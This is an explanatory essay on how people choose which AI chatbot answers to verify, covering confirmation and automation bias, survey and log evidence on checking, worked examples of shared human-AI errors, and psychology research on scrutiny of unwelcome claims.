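# Selective verification: how people check AI answers that contradict their beliefs

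## What it means to check AI answers selectively

Selective verification is the practice of checking some of an AI system's answers but not others. Anyone who uses a chatbot regularly does this, because there is too much to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly nine in ten utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. The question is how people choose which answers to check, and in particular whether they check answers that contradict their beliefs more often than answers that agree with them.

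A tenant who has just moved out of a flat asks a chatbot whether the landlord must return her deposit within thirty days. She believes so, and the chatbot's answer is yes. She then asks whether the landlord may keep part of the deposit to pay for repainting. She believes not, but the answer is again yes. She looks up the repainting rule on the housing authority's website but doesn't check the deadline. Most people would probably do the same. But both answers came from the same system, and the one about the deadline may be wrong. If so, she will go on believing it, and the chatbot's answer will look like a second opinion that supports her.

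Some users say they check AI answers selectively. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interpretive study of how people handle chatbot errors, said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Whether an answer seems wrong depends a good deal on what the person already believed, so someone who follows this rule will do much of their checking on answers that contradict their beliefs. Yazan and colleagues also suspect that people don't investigate answers that confirm their beliefs, but they partly infer this from the finding that people favour search results that fit their beliefs, which is slightly different from leaving AI answers unchecked.

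The tenant's second answer was both unwelcome and unexpected, but an answer can be unwelcome without being unexpected. Someone who dreads a diagnosis but fully expects it receives bad news that agrees with their belief. An agreeing answer matches what the person believed before seeing it, and a contradicting answer conflicts with that belief, whatever the person was hoping for.

### Checking, accepting and changing one's mind

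Checking, or verification, means seeking evidence beyond the answer, such as by opening a source, running a search, redoing a calculation or asking someone else. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which the most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied, and seeing what other internet users had said. Scrutiny is a broader term for any extra effort a person spends judging an answer. If the tenant only rereads the repainting answer carefully, she is scrutinising it without checking it.

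Acceptance means using an answer or acting as though it were true. A person can accept an answer without checking it or changing their mind. For example, a clerk might enter the AI's figure on a form because office rules require it, but still think the figure is wrong.

A person whom the AI has just contradicted can check the answer first or decide straight away. To decide, they either override the AI, keeping their own judgement, or switch, adopting the AI's answer. Checking only postpones this choice. After reading the housing authority's page, the tenant still has to override or switch, but now with evidence to go on.

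*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured two immediate responses to contradiction by an AI: overriding and switching. Its 81 participants read short descriptions of patients, picked a diagnosis, heard a scripted AI recommendation and then picked again. The recommendation contradicted the participant in 324 trials. Participants overrode it in 176 of those and switched in 148. The procedure had no step for looking anything up, so the experiment did not measure checking.

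That gap is common in the research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found two popular measures of behaviour. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share in which they change their first decision after seeing it. Neither measure records what people do between seeing the advice and making their final decision. A high switch fraction could come from people who defer to the AI without checking, or from people who check every contradiction and keep finding that the AI was right.

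Agreement is even harder to interpret. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, an observer can't tell whether the person then relied on the AI or kept their own view, because the final answer is the same either way.

Researchers who observe checking define it by what they can record. Yazan and colleagues gave participants a browser extension that logged every page they visited. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports clicks on the links that came with an answer and participants' own web searches. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used 489,283 recorded chatbot exchanges and classified the user's next message as accepting, checking or challenging. They count a message such as "Are you sure?" as checking, even though it asks the same system that made the claim,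 and they use "scrutiny" for checking and challenging combined. A user who opens a website without mentioning it, is satisfied and moves on to the next question counts as accepting. Estimates of how often people check therefore depend heavily on the method, and figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Two well-known and easily confused biases can affect how people treat AI answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) define both in *Confirmation bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and to disregard or undervalue information that conflicts with them.

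When the AI agrees with the user, a bias toward trusting the AI and a bias toward the user's own opinion both predict that the user will accept the answer without checking it. Observing this behaviour therefore can't show which bias caused it.

When an AI answer contradicts a user's belief, confirmation bias predicts that the user will doubt the AI, look harder for a flaw in its answer and tend to override it. Automation bias predicts that the user will switch to the AI's answer, probably without checking it. The tenant's case fits confirmation bias, because the contradicting answer gets the extra attention. A user with a strong automation bias would have looked up neither rule.

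Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that counting how often people change their answers is not enough to settle which bias dominates. Someone who simply defers to the AI will often change their answer when it contradicts them and never when it agrees, even with no preference for information that supports their beliefs. The researchers propose looking at confidence as well. Under pure deference, they expect confidence to rise after agreement about as much as it falls after contradiction, whereas under confirmation bias it should rise after agreement but barely fall after contradiction.

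The contrast is clearest when the person already had a view on the particular question before the AI answered, but often they didn't. Recchia and colleagues consider people whose job is to evaluate an AI, and who may assume that it is highly competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. For such a person, "the AI is probably right" is itself a prior belief, so confirmation bias leads them to favour the AI's answer, much as automation bias would. This is one reason experimenters commonly ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies.

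Neither overriding the AI's answer nor switching to it is a bias in itself. Sometimes the AI is right and the person should switch. Determining how often requires knowing how the person's errors overlap with the AI's.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a user and an AI answer the same 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them right. The user answers first and gets 700 right, and the AI gets 800 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI has the same accuracy on the questions the user gets right as on those the user gets wrong.

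Of the 700 questions the user gets right, the AI gets 560 (80%) right and 140 wrong. Of the 300 the user gets wrong, the AI gets 240 (80%) right and 60 wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| User wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each question has only two options, so the user and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agree on 560 + 60 = 620 questions and disagree on 240 + 140 = 380. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give the general formula for two independent decision makers with accuracies *p* and *q*. The share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which for 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

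Users override the AI or switch to its answer only in the 380 disagreements. In 240 of them only the AI is right, so switching corrects the user's mistake and overriding keeps it. In the other 140 only the user is right, so switching introduces a mistake and overriding avoids one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measures automation bias by switches of this second kind, in which a person gives up a correct first judgement for a wrong output. A user who always overrides ends with 700 right answers, and one who always switches ends with 800. A user who checks every disagreement, and whose checks never fail, ends with 560 + 380 = 940.

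The missing 60 are shared errors, where the user and the AI give the same wrong answer. An AI error that matches the person's own error and so strengthens it is called false confirmation, and researchers have observed it among pathologists. The 60 make up roughly one in ten of the 620 agreeing answers, and to the user they look the same as the 560 on which both are right. Someone who checks only contradictions will miss all 60, however careful the checks.

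People who use one AI system to audit another face the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call shared error the blind spot of oversight that relies on disagreement. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), which compares AI systems that extract loan terms from company filings, notes that if every system makes the same error, no statistic computed from their outputs will expose it. To find such errors, somebody has to check undisputed answers against outside evidence.

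(With three or more options the picture is slightly better, since the user and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement then gives a reason to look.)

### How safe is the assumption of independence?

Assuming that errors are independent makes the arithmetic easy, but it is a strong assumption. The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, in his *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation, 2019), first treated the errors of judges in a court as independent. He then warned that some causes of error affect everyone who hears the case, so judges err together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

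A user and an AI can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Some questions are hard for everybody. An AI that learned from human writing may also have absorbed common human mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) raise this possibility about medical text in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. The AI may also have seen the user's opinion before answering. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model reproduced all of a clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. The sample was only 58 cases, but the difference is large. The user's and the AI's answers are plausibly independent only if the user leaves their own answer out of the question.

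Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how much correlation matters. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the rate of shared error is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The formula was applied to pairs of AI models, but the algebra is the same for a person and a model. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the first term gives the 60 shared errors in 1,000 already found, and the second adds about 18 more for every 0.1 of correlation.

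Measured correlations vary with the task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human raters and AI models. In the example, that correlation would raise the shared errors from 60 to about 135 and cut the disagreements from 380 to about 230, with the user still getting 700 right and the AI 800. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) also found positively correlated errors in human and AI predictions on forecasting and social science questions.

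In other cases, human and AI errors are closer to independent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested how well lay people and AI models could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and the two groups' errors were largely uncorrelated. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the judgments of an expert panel and an AI system on 89 pitches in management. Both were wrong on the same 20, when about 19 would be expected if their errors were independent.

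So 60 shared errors is a reasonable estimate, and if anything a low one. The total accuracies alone would allow any number from 0 to 200, but most factors that make the errors dependent on each other increase the number shared.

### Raters and overseers

The user in the example may also be helping to train an AI model. Developers train many models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers or choose between them, and training adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. A rater who relies on memory alone could mark all 60 shared errors as correct.

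Human oversight of AI means that people keep the ability to judge what a system does and to correct or stop it. In one common arrangement, a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this as "human in the loop". Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would let people oversee a system even when it knows more than they do. People's disagreement with such a system is a less reliable guide to where it has gone wrong.

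## How often people check AI answers and what prompts them

Most people who use chatbots say they check some of the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. In that May 2025 survey, 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. Among the 187 chatbot users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, who were mainly from Germany and Switzerland, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

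All but a few people in both studies check AI answers at least sometimes, but only 1.4% of the American respondents always check, compared with 38% of the European participants. Much of that gap probably comes from how the studies asked about checking. The American respondents rated how often they took each of seven specific steps, such as looking for more information online or talking to someone with expertise. The European participants mostly described their habits in their own words, which makes it easier to say "always" loosely. Some who said they always check also admitted relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries.

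*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. This is compatible with the American figures, because the same person can check some answers and not others.

### What people do when someone is recording

Recorded behaviour shows much less checking, at least of the sources that come with an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The researchers gave no instructions about the references and counted how often the students hovered over or clicked them. Both rates were below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates,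 about 22% for hovering and about 12% for clicking. The sample is tiny, but the students were asked to judge accuracy, so they probably checked more than people normally do.

A much larger set of records comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, which tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed a summary and 15% of those that didn't. Many of these searches were presumably for things hardly anyone would bother to check.

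### Why self-reports and logs differ

The survey and log figures differ partly because the surveys count people who check, while the logs count answers that people check. If 95% of users each checked one answer in twenty, a survey would show that nearly everyone checks, and a log would show checks on fewer than 5% of answers.

People may also exaggerate how often they check, because they know they should. In interviews about Microsoft's Copilot for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), participants commonly said they would need to fact-check any result with real-world consequences before acting on it. Some survey answers may likewise describe what people think they should do rather than what they do.

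Logs have the opposite problem because they miss checks made elsewhere. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude chatbot, acknowledges this limit in its study, which looked for signs of fact-checking in 9,830 conversations. Clicks on a chatbot's links are an especially poor guide to how often people check. In the browser logs that Yazan and colleagues analyzed, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of visits to ordinary websites, and people who wanted to check ran their own searches.

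*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports both self-reports and logs from the same experiment. Participants who saw a plain AI answer said they searched the internet for roughly half of the questions, but the logs show about one search for every three questions. Either people overstated their searching or some of them searched outside the experiment's search panel. For links, the self-reports and logs were much closer.

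### An experiment that logged every visit

The most detailed record of checking comes from Yazan and colleagues. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question from the start, and was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. Participants were also randomly assigned a chatbot style. Half saw a neutral chatbot, and the rest saw a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or look anywhere else they liked. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

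On any given question, 36–38% of participants opened no outside page. Most participants were consistent across the six questions. Not counting other chatbots and AI summaries, 82 people opened an ordinary website on every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one on some questions but not others.

The researchers then tried to predict whether a participant would open an ordinary website on a particular question. Whether the chatbot was right and how warm it was made no detectable difference, but a participant whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening a site. The published estimates imply that stable differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that remains after accounting for trust, and that differences between the six questions account for none of it.

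People also checked more when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. This is the only sign that checking depended on the particular question, but participants rated the difficulty after answering. Someone who had just found a website contradicting the chatbot would naturally rate the question as harder for it.

The finding about trust has a similar weakness. The researchers treat trust as something participants brought with them, but they measured it at the end of the experiment. By then, the participants who had checked had often seen the chatbot get things wrong, so checking may have lowered their trust. That could explain some of the association, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, since some participants described a general trust or distrust of chatbots. One said, "I kind of blindly trust it".

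When participants later explained how they had decided whether to trust the answers, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. Most cited intuition, saying they checked when an answer sounded wrong. These accounts don't match the log well, since only 54 people opened an ordinary website sometimes but not always. Many participants seem to have thought they were checking selectively when they were following a fixed habit.

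People in the sample probably checked more than people usually do. Most of those invited dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software, and those who stayed knew it was recording their visits.

The main limitation for studying selective verification is that the researchers didn't record what participants believed before seeing the chatbot's answer, so the experiment can't show whether they checked answers that contradicted their beliefs more often than answers that agreed with them. Many participants may have had no belief to contradict, since they rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 on a seven-point scale.

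### When a check is worth the trouble

It would be foolish to check everything. A check is worth making when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check will catch the error, *L* is the loss that catching it would avoid, and *k* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong about the deadline for returning her deposit. If it is wrong, checking the housing authority's website would reveal the mistake nine times out of ten, and acting on the wrong answer would cost her $200. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $200 = $18, which easily justifies five minutes of reading. If the mistake would cost her only $1, the check is worth nine cents and she should skip it.

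Nobody does this calculation for every answer, but some people reason in much the same way. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported checking more when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. An answer that contradicts a person's beliefs can also raise their estimate of *p*, which is how beliefs enter the rule.

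The rule is a simplification because it ignores that checking sometimes leads people to abandon a correct answer. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and an interface with both a search engine and a chatbot. Before using it, 59% correctly said that traction doesn't help lower back pain. Afterwards only 14% did, and their confidence had risen from about 2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

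People often cite the stakes, which determine *L*, as a reason for checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% of respondents said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. More said they wanted to be sure of the facts for their own benefit (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%). These figures are self-reported, and none of the experiments described here that recorded checking varied the stakes, so they can't show how far people act on what they say about stakes.

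**Effort.** Checking takes time, and one interviewee in the same research said she probably wouldn't look at the sources if she were in a rush. Making checks easier lowers *k*, but it can also lower *c*. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI had extracted details correctly from science articles, when about 30% of its answers were wrong. Some participants were given the whole article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some an AI-written explanation. The paragraphs made the work faster with little loss of accuracy. The explanations also made it faster, but the people who used them missed more errors.

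Even laborious checking may catch few errors. In the 88 tasks that Mayerhofer and colleagues observed, using at least one verification tactic had a correlation of only 0.03 with reaching the right answer. That may understate the value of checking, because people tended to use both tools, and so compare them, on the harder questions. Many of the checks were also superficial. The most common was to judge a website by its source. Another was to compare its content with what the participant already knew, which is scrutiny rather than checking.

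Visits to ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy in Yazan and colleagues' study either, and the choice of questions is a likely reason. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so people who searched could easily find the same mistake again. This can also happen outside experiments. Interviewees in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* often checked Copilot with the search engines they believed it had used to produce its answer. When the check and the answer share a source, *c* can be close to zero.

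**Expertise.** Knowing a subject can make a person check less or check better. An expert can spot some errors without looking anything up, and also knows where to look. But people can feel knowledgeable without being right. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, participants who relied on the chatbot alone had started out more confident than those who used both tools, but no more likely to be correct. The only check in 17 chatbot-only tasks was one person's request that the chatbot provide supporting studies.

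In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" didn't check answers detectably more often. But they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they made better use of what they found when they checked.

**Fluency and warmth.** A well-written answer can lower a person's estimate of *p* without being any more accurate. One of the health participants accepted the chatbot's answer, saying "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered." Anthropic found that when Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. This may be because the output looked polished, but it may also be because facts matter less in some of these tasks or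 because people test the product elsewhere.

Warmth seems to work differently, though only one experiment here varied it. Making the chatbot warmer didn't change how often participants checked its answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would end up agreeing with a wrong one. Warmth apparently influenced them later, when they had to choose between conflicting sources.

### What displays of uncertainty do

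If people checked according to the rule, telling them how uncertain the AI is should help them decide which answers to check. Some people expect to use the information this way. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* said a confidence label would show "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, and concluded, "I wouldn't need to do that".

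*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested several such displays. Its 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI that was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw plain answers. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram that broke the answer into claims, with a score for each. A fourth saw shading on the individual words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

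The diagram reduced checking. Link clicks fell from 0.56 per question with plain answers to 0.32 with the diagram, and searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The other two displays had no significant effect on clicks or searches. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself, which fits the second interviewee's remark. Shading made people agree with the AI more often without making them check less.

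With plain answers or shaded words, people checked about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong. With the diagram, they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and clicked links roughly three-quarters more often. With the single score, they reported searching more but using the AI's links less when it was wrong, and their logged behaviour showed no significant difference.

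The diagram led to fewer checks but directed more of them at errors. This didn't make people more accurate. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant difference. The questions may have been too hard for lay people to settle with a search. It is also unclear whether the uncertainty scores led people to the errors, since people can make extra checks on a wrong answer just because their first check turns up a conflict.

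### Does belief matter much?

There is a serious argument that whether an AI answer contradicts people's beliefs has little effect on whether they check it. On this view, people leave most answers unchecked because checking is a nuisance and they have settled habits. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues fits this view well. Of its 199 participants, 145 either opened an ordinary website on every question or never opened one. Nothing about a particular answer, including whether it contradicted their beliefs, changed that choice. The remaining participants, at most 54 people, were deciding case by case.

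A strong bias in which answers people check would matter little if they rarely checked any. Take again the user and the AI who answer the same 1,000 questions, where the AI makes 200 errors and the user shares 60 of them. Suppose the user checks 6% of contradicting answers and 2% of agreeing ones. About 190 of the AI's errors then go unchecked. Removing the bias by checking 6% of the agreeing answers too would reduce that only to 188, while checking 30% of all answers would reduce it to 140. When checking is this rare, making it easier or more habitual would expose more errors than changing which answers people check.

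This argument is strongest where checking is rare, as it seems to be in everyday search. Where people check more, the bias does more harm. A user who checked 60% of contradicting answers and 20% of agreeing ones would leave 48 of the 60 shared errors unchecked, compared with 24 if both rates were 60%. Shared errors most need checking because the user can't avoid them by overriding the AI.

The evidence for habit also comes from questions on which few people had firm opinions. Belief could have little effect on checking there, so habit was bound to look important. The two explanations can both be true. Habit and the time and effort of checking may determine how many answers a person checks, while belief determines which ones. Someone who checks only three answers in a hundred may have picked all three because they seemed wrong.

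## Why people examine unwelcome claims harder, and when that is reasonable

In a 1992 study of how people respond to unwelcome claims, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency (Decision Science News, *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*). Participants put saliva on a test strip, which was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad result took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test.

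In another of the pair's experiments, people judged a student from information on a stack of cards. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, while people who disliked him soon stopped.

Repeating the test is a form of checking, but Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied scrutiny that involves no checking. They surveyed University of Michigan students about issues such as the death penalty, abortion and hitting children. Four to six weeks later, 54 of these students read two short arguments on each of seven issues, one for each side. They rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, with instructions to ignore whether they agreed with it.

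On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent significantly longer reading them. They then had three minutes per issue to write down their thoughts on one of the conclusions. They generally wrote more about conclusions they disagreed with, and much of it was objections. The students said they knew least about the two issues that didn't fit the pattern, which were executing murderers under 16 and randomly testing drivers for alcohol.

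Edwards and Smith suggest that when an argument conflicts with a person's beliefs, the person searches their memory for something to undermine it. They mostly find things they already believed. Some students also repeated a point they had already made, though the instructions had asked for distinct arguments. One student, responding to the claim that gay and lesbian couples shouldn't adopt, wrote that such couples can provide as much care as heterosexuals, and then that they can provide as much monitoring and money. So people can spend longer scrutinising a claim without doing it any better.

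*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) provides more encouraging evidence. Participants answered five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another person's answer and explanation. On one problem, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had never given.

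In two experiments, with 237 and 174 participants, roughly half said afterwards that they had noticed the swap. Of those who hadn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. They were also fairly good at telling which arguments to reject, turning down 66% and 69% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% and 43% of those for right ones. When participants in the second experiment had merely reconsidered their own quick answers, they had changed about as many right answers (13%) as wrong ones (17%).

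People who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so these figures come disproportionately from people who had got it wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that disagreement can make people judge an argument more accurately as well as more harshly.

Thinking hard about each disagreement can still leave a user slightly worse off than always adopting the AI's answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, the user and the AI disagree on 380, of which only the AI is right on 240 and only the user on 140. Suppose the user thinks hard about each disagreement, looks nothing up, and rejects right and wrong answers at the rates in the first experiment. The user then accepts about 142 of the AI's 240 right answers and rejects about 92 of its 140 wrong ones, for a total of 234 right answers. Adopting the AI's answer every time would give 240. Logic problems are a rough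 guide to other questions, but they are unusually easy to settle by thought alone, so hard thinking would probably do worse on a question about housing law.

### Wanting and expecting

Healthy people neither want nor expect an enzyme deficiency, so a person who retests after a bad result may be resisting bad news or sensibly doubting an unlikely result. Psychologists had been arguing for decades about how to tell these explanations apart when Ditto returned to the problem with other colleagues in 2003. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of wishful reasoning. On their view, people draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible to them, not because they want them to be true.

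Kunda argues that wishes affect reasoning, but only within limits. People who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't find one, they usually give up the conclusion. In an experiment that Edwards and Smith describe, Kunda gave people an argument linking caffeine to a disease that supposedly occurs only in women. Women found the argument weaker than men did, though presumably neither group knew much about the disease. A determined critic could reply that a healthy woman who drinks coffee can count her own health as evidence against the claim, while a man can't.

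In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), Dawson, Gilovich and Regan gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that classed each of them as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. Each student then tested a rule about a sample of monks and rabbis, either that everyone low in lability had died early or that everyone high in lability had.

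Students saw four cards, each standing for one man, with his lability on one side and his age at death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The students had to choose the two cards that would test a rule. If the rule is that everyone low in lability died early, the right choices are "low" and "late death", because a man who was low in lability and died late would refute it. People usually overlook the "late death" card.

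Two of the 20 students whose own group was safe under the rule (10%) chose correctly, compared with 11 of the 24 whose group the rule linked to early death (46%). Dawson and colleagues explain this with Gilovich's earlier distinction. People ask of a welcome claim, "Can I believe this?" and of an unwelcome one, "Must I believe this?" The students had only just learned their own classification, so few of them can have had an opinion about lability and lifespan. The result is hard to explain without the students' wishes, though not quite impossible, since a healthy student who expects a long life would find the threatening rule surprising as well as unpleasant.

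Expectation can have similar effects when people have little at stake. Dawson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tested a rule about a drug after reading that its maker might be disreputable. When they were also told to try to refute the rule, about 35% chose the right cards, compared with around 20% in a typical study. Expectation also affects how experts read evidence. Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1998) gave clinicians batteries of psychological test results and suggested a diagnosis of either borderline or paranoid personality disorder. The clinicians gave higher ratings to whichever diagnosis had been suggested, though they had no obvious reason to want one rather than the other.

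Strong feelings probably add to the effect of disagreement. In Edwards and Smith's second experiment, 85 students read an argument against the death penalty. Among students who supported the death penalty, those with stronger feelings rated the argument as weaker, even though the researchers had selected students with similar factual knowledge. The evidence is modest, because the overall interaction between belief and feeling narrowly missed statistical significance.

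For AI answers, the two causes predict the same behaviour in some cases and different behaviour in others. The tenant who asked a chatbot about her deposit could receive any of these answers:

| The chatbot's answer | If expectation drives scrutiny | If wishes drive scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within thirty days (expected, welcome) | She accepts it | She accepts it |
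| The landlord owes her twice the deposit (unexpected, welcome) | She examines it | She accepts it |
| She must pay for the carpet she burned (expected, unwelcome) | She accepts it | She examines it |
| The landlord may charge her for repainting (unexpected, unwelcome) | She examines it | She examines it |

People may check an answer harder because they don't believe it or because they don't like it. Researchers can separate these two causes only by testing pleasant surprises and expected bad news. They can't do it by comparing answers people believe and like with answers they neither believe nor like, because belief and liking change together.

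Which AI errors people miss depends on whether their expectations or their wishes drive scrutiny. If expectations do, people will miss errors that match what they already think. They will also miss errors they would like to be true, however surprising, if wishes drive scrutiny. Many questions people ask chatbots are about facts they have no stake in, and expectation is probably the main cause of scrutiny in those cases. On health, money and politics, people often have both a belief and a preference.

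People can also simply want to be right. Kunda reviews experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully and showed less bias. Telling participants they would have to do this helped only if they were told before they saw the information, not afterwards, even if they had yet to give their judgement. If the same is true of AI answers, a user who finds out how much depends on an answer only after reading it may have read it too casually.

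### When it makes sense to check only disagreements

Checking unwelcome answers harder can be a sensible way to save effort as well as a bias. In the example with 1,000 questions, the AI is wrong in 60 of the 620 answers that agree with the user (9.7%) and 140 of the 380 that disagree (36.8%), so an answer that contradicts the user is nearly four times as likely to be wrong.

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does 10 units of harm, a check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, and a check catches 90% of errors. A check is then worthwhile only if the answer has more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11.1%) of being wrong. Suppose also that the chance of error is 36.8% for answers that contradict the person's belief and 9.7% for answers that agree with it. Checking a contradicting answer prevents an average of 0.368 × 0.9 × 10 ≈ 3.3 units of harm, while checking an agreeing one prevents only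 0.097 × 0.9 × 10 ≈ 0.87 units, which is less than the effort of the check.

This assumes that the user would accept the AI's answer without checking. A user who would reject it without checking has even more reason to check, because the user is wrong in 240 of the 380 disagreements (63%).

The sensible policy is therefore to check every disagreement and no agreements, which is also what a person with a strong confirmation bias might do. This policy leaves 60 of the AI's 200 errors unexamined. Checking all 620 agreements would catch 54 of those errors and save 540 units, but the checks would use 620, so skipping them isn't careless.

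The margin is small, though. If a wrong answer caused a loss of 12 instead of 10, checking the answers the user agrees with would save 648 and be worthwhile. The policy also depends on the user's errors being independent of the AI's.

### What happens when the errors overlap

Suppose the user and the AI share 120 errors instead of 60, while the user still gets 700 questions right and the AI still gets 800. They now agree on 740 questions, and the AI is wrong on 120 of those, or 16.2%. Checking an agreement is worth about 1.46, so the user should check agreements as well as disagreements. A user who checks only disagreements misses 120 of the AI's 200 errors.

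The advice reverses with far fewer than 120 shared errors. If the person and the AI share *s* errors, they agree on 500 + 2*s* questions, so the AI is wrong in *s*/(500 + 2*s*) of those agreements. That fraction passes one in nine when *s* reaches 72, only 12 more than independence predicts.

| Shared errors | Agreements | AI wrong when they agree | Disagreements | AI wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
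| 60 | 620 | 9.7% | 380 | 36.8% |
| 72 | 644 | 11.2% | 356 | 36.0% |
| 120 | 740 | 16.2% | 260 | 30.8% |
| 167 | 834 | 20.0% | 166 | 19.9% |

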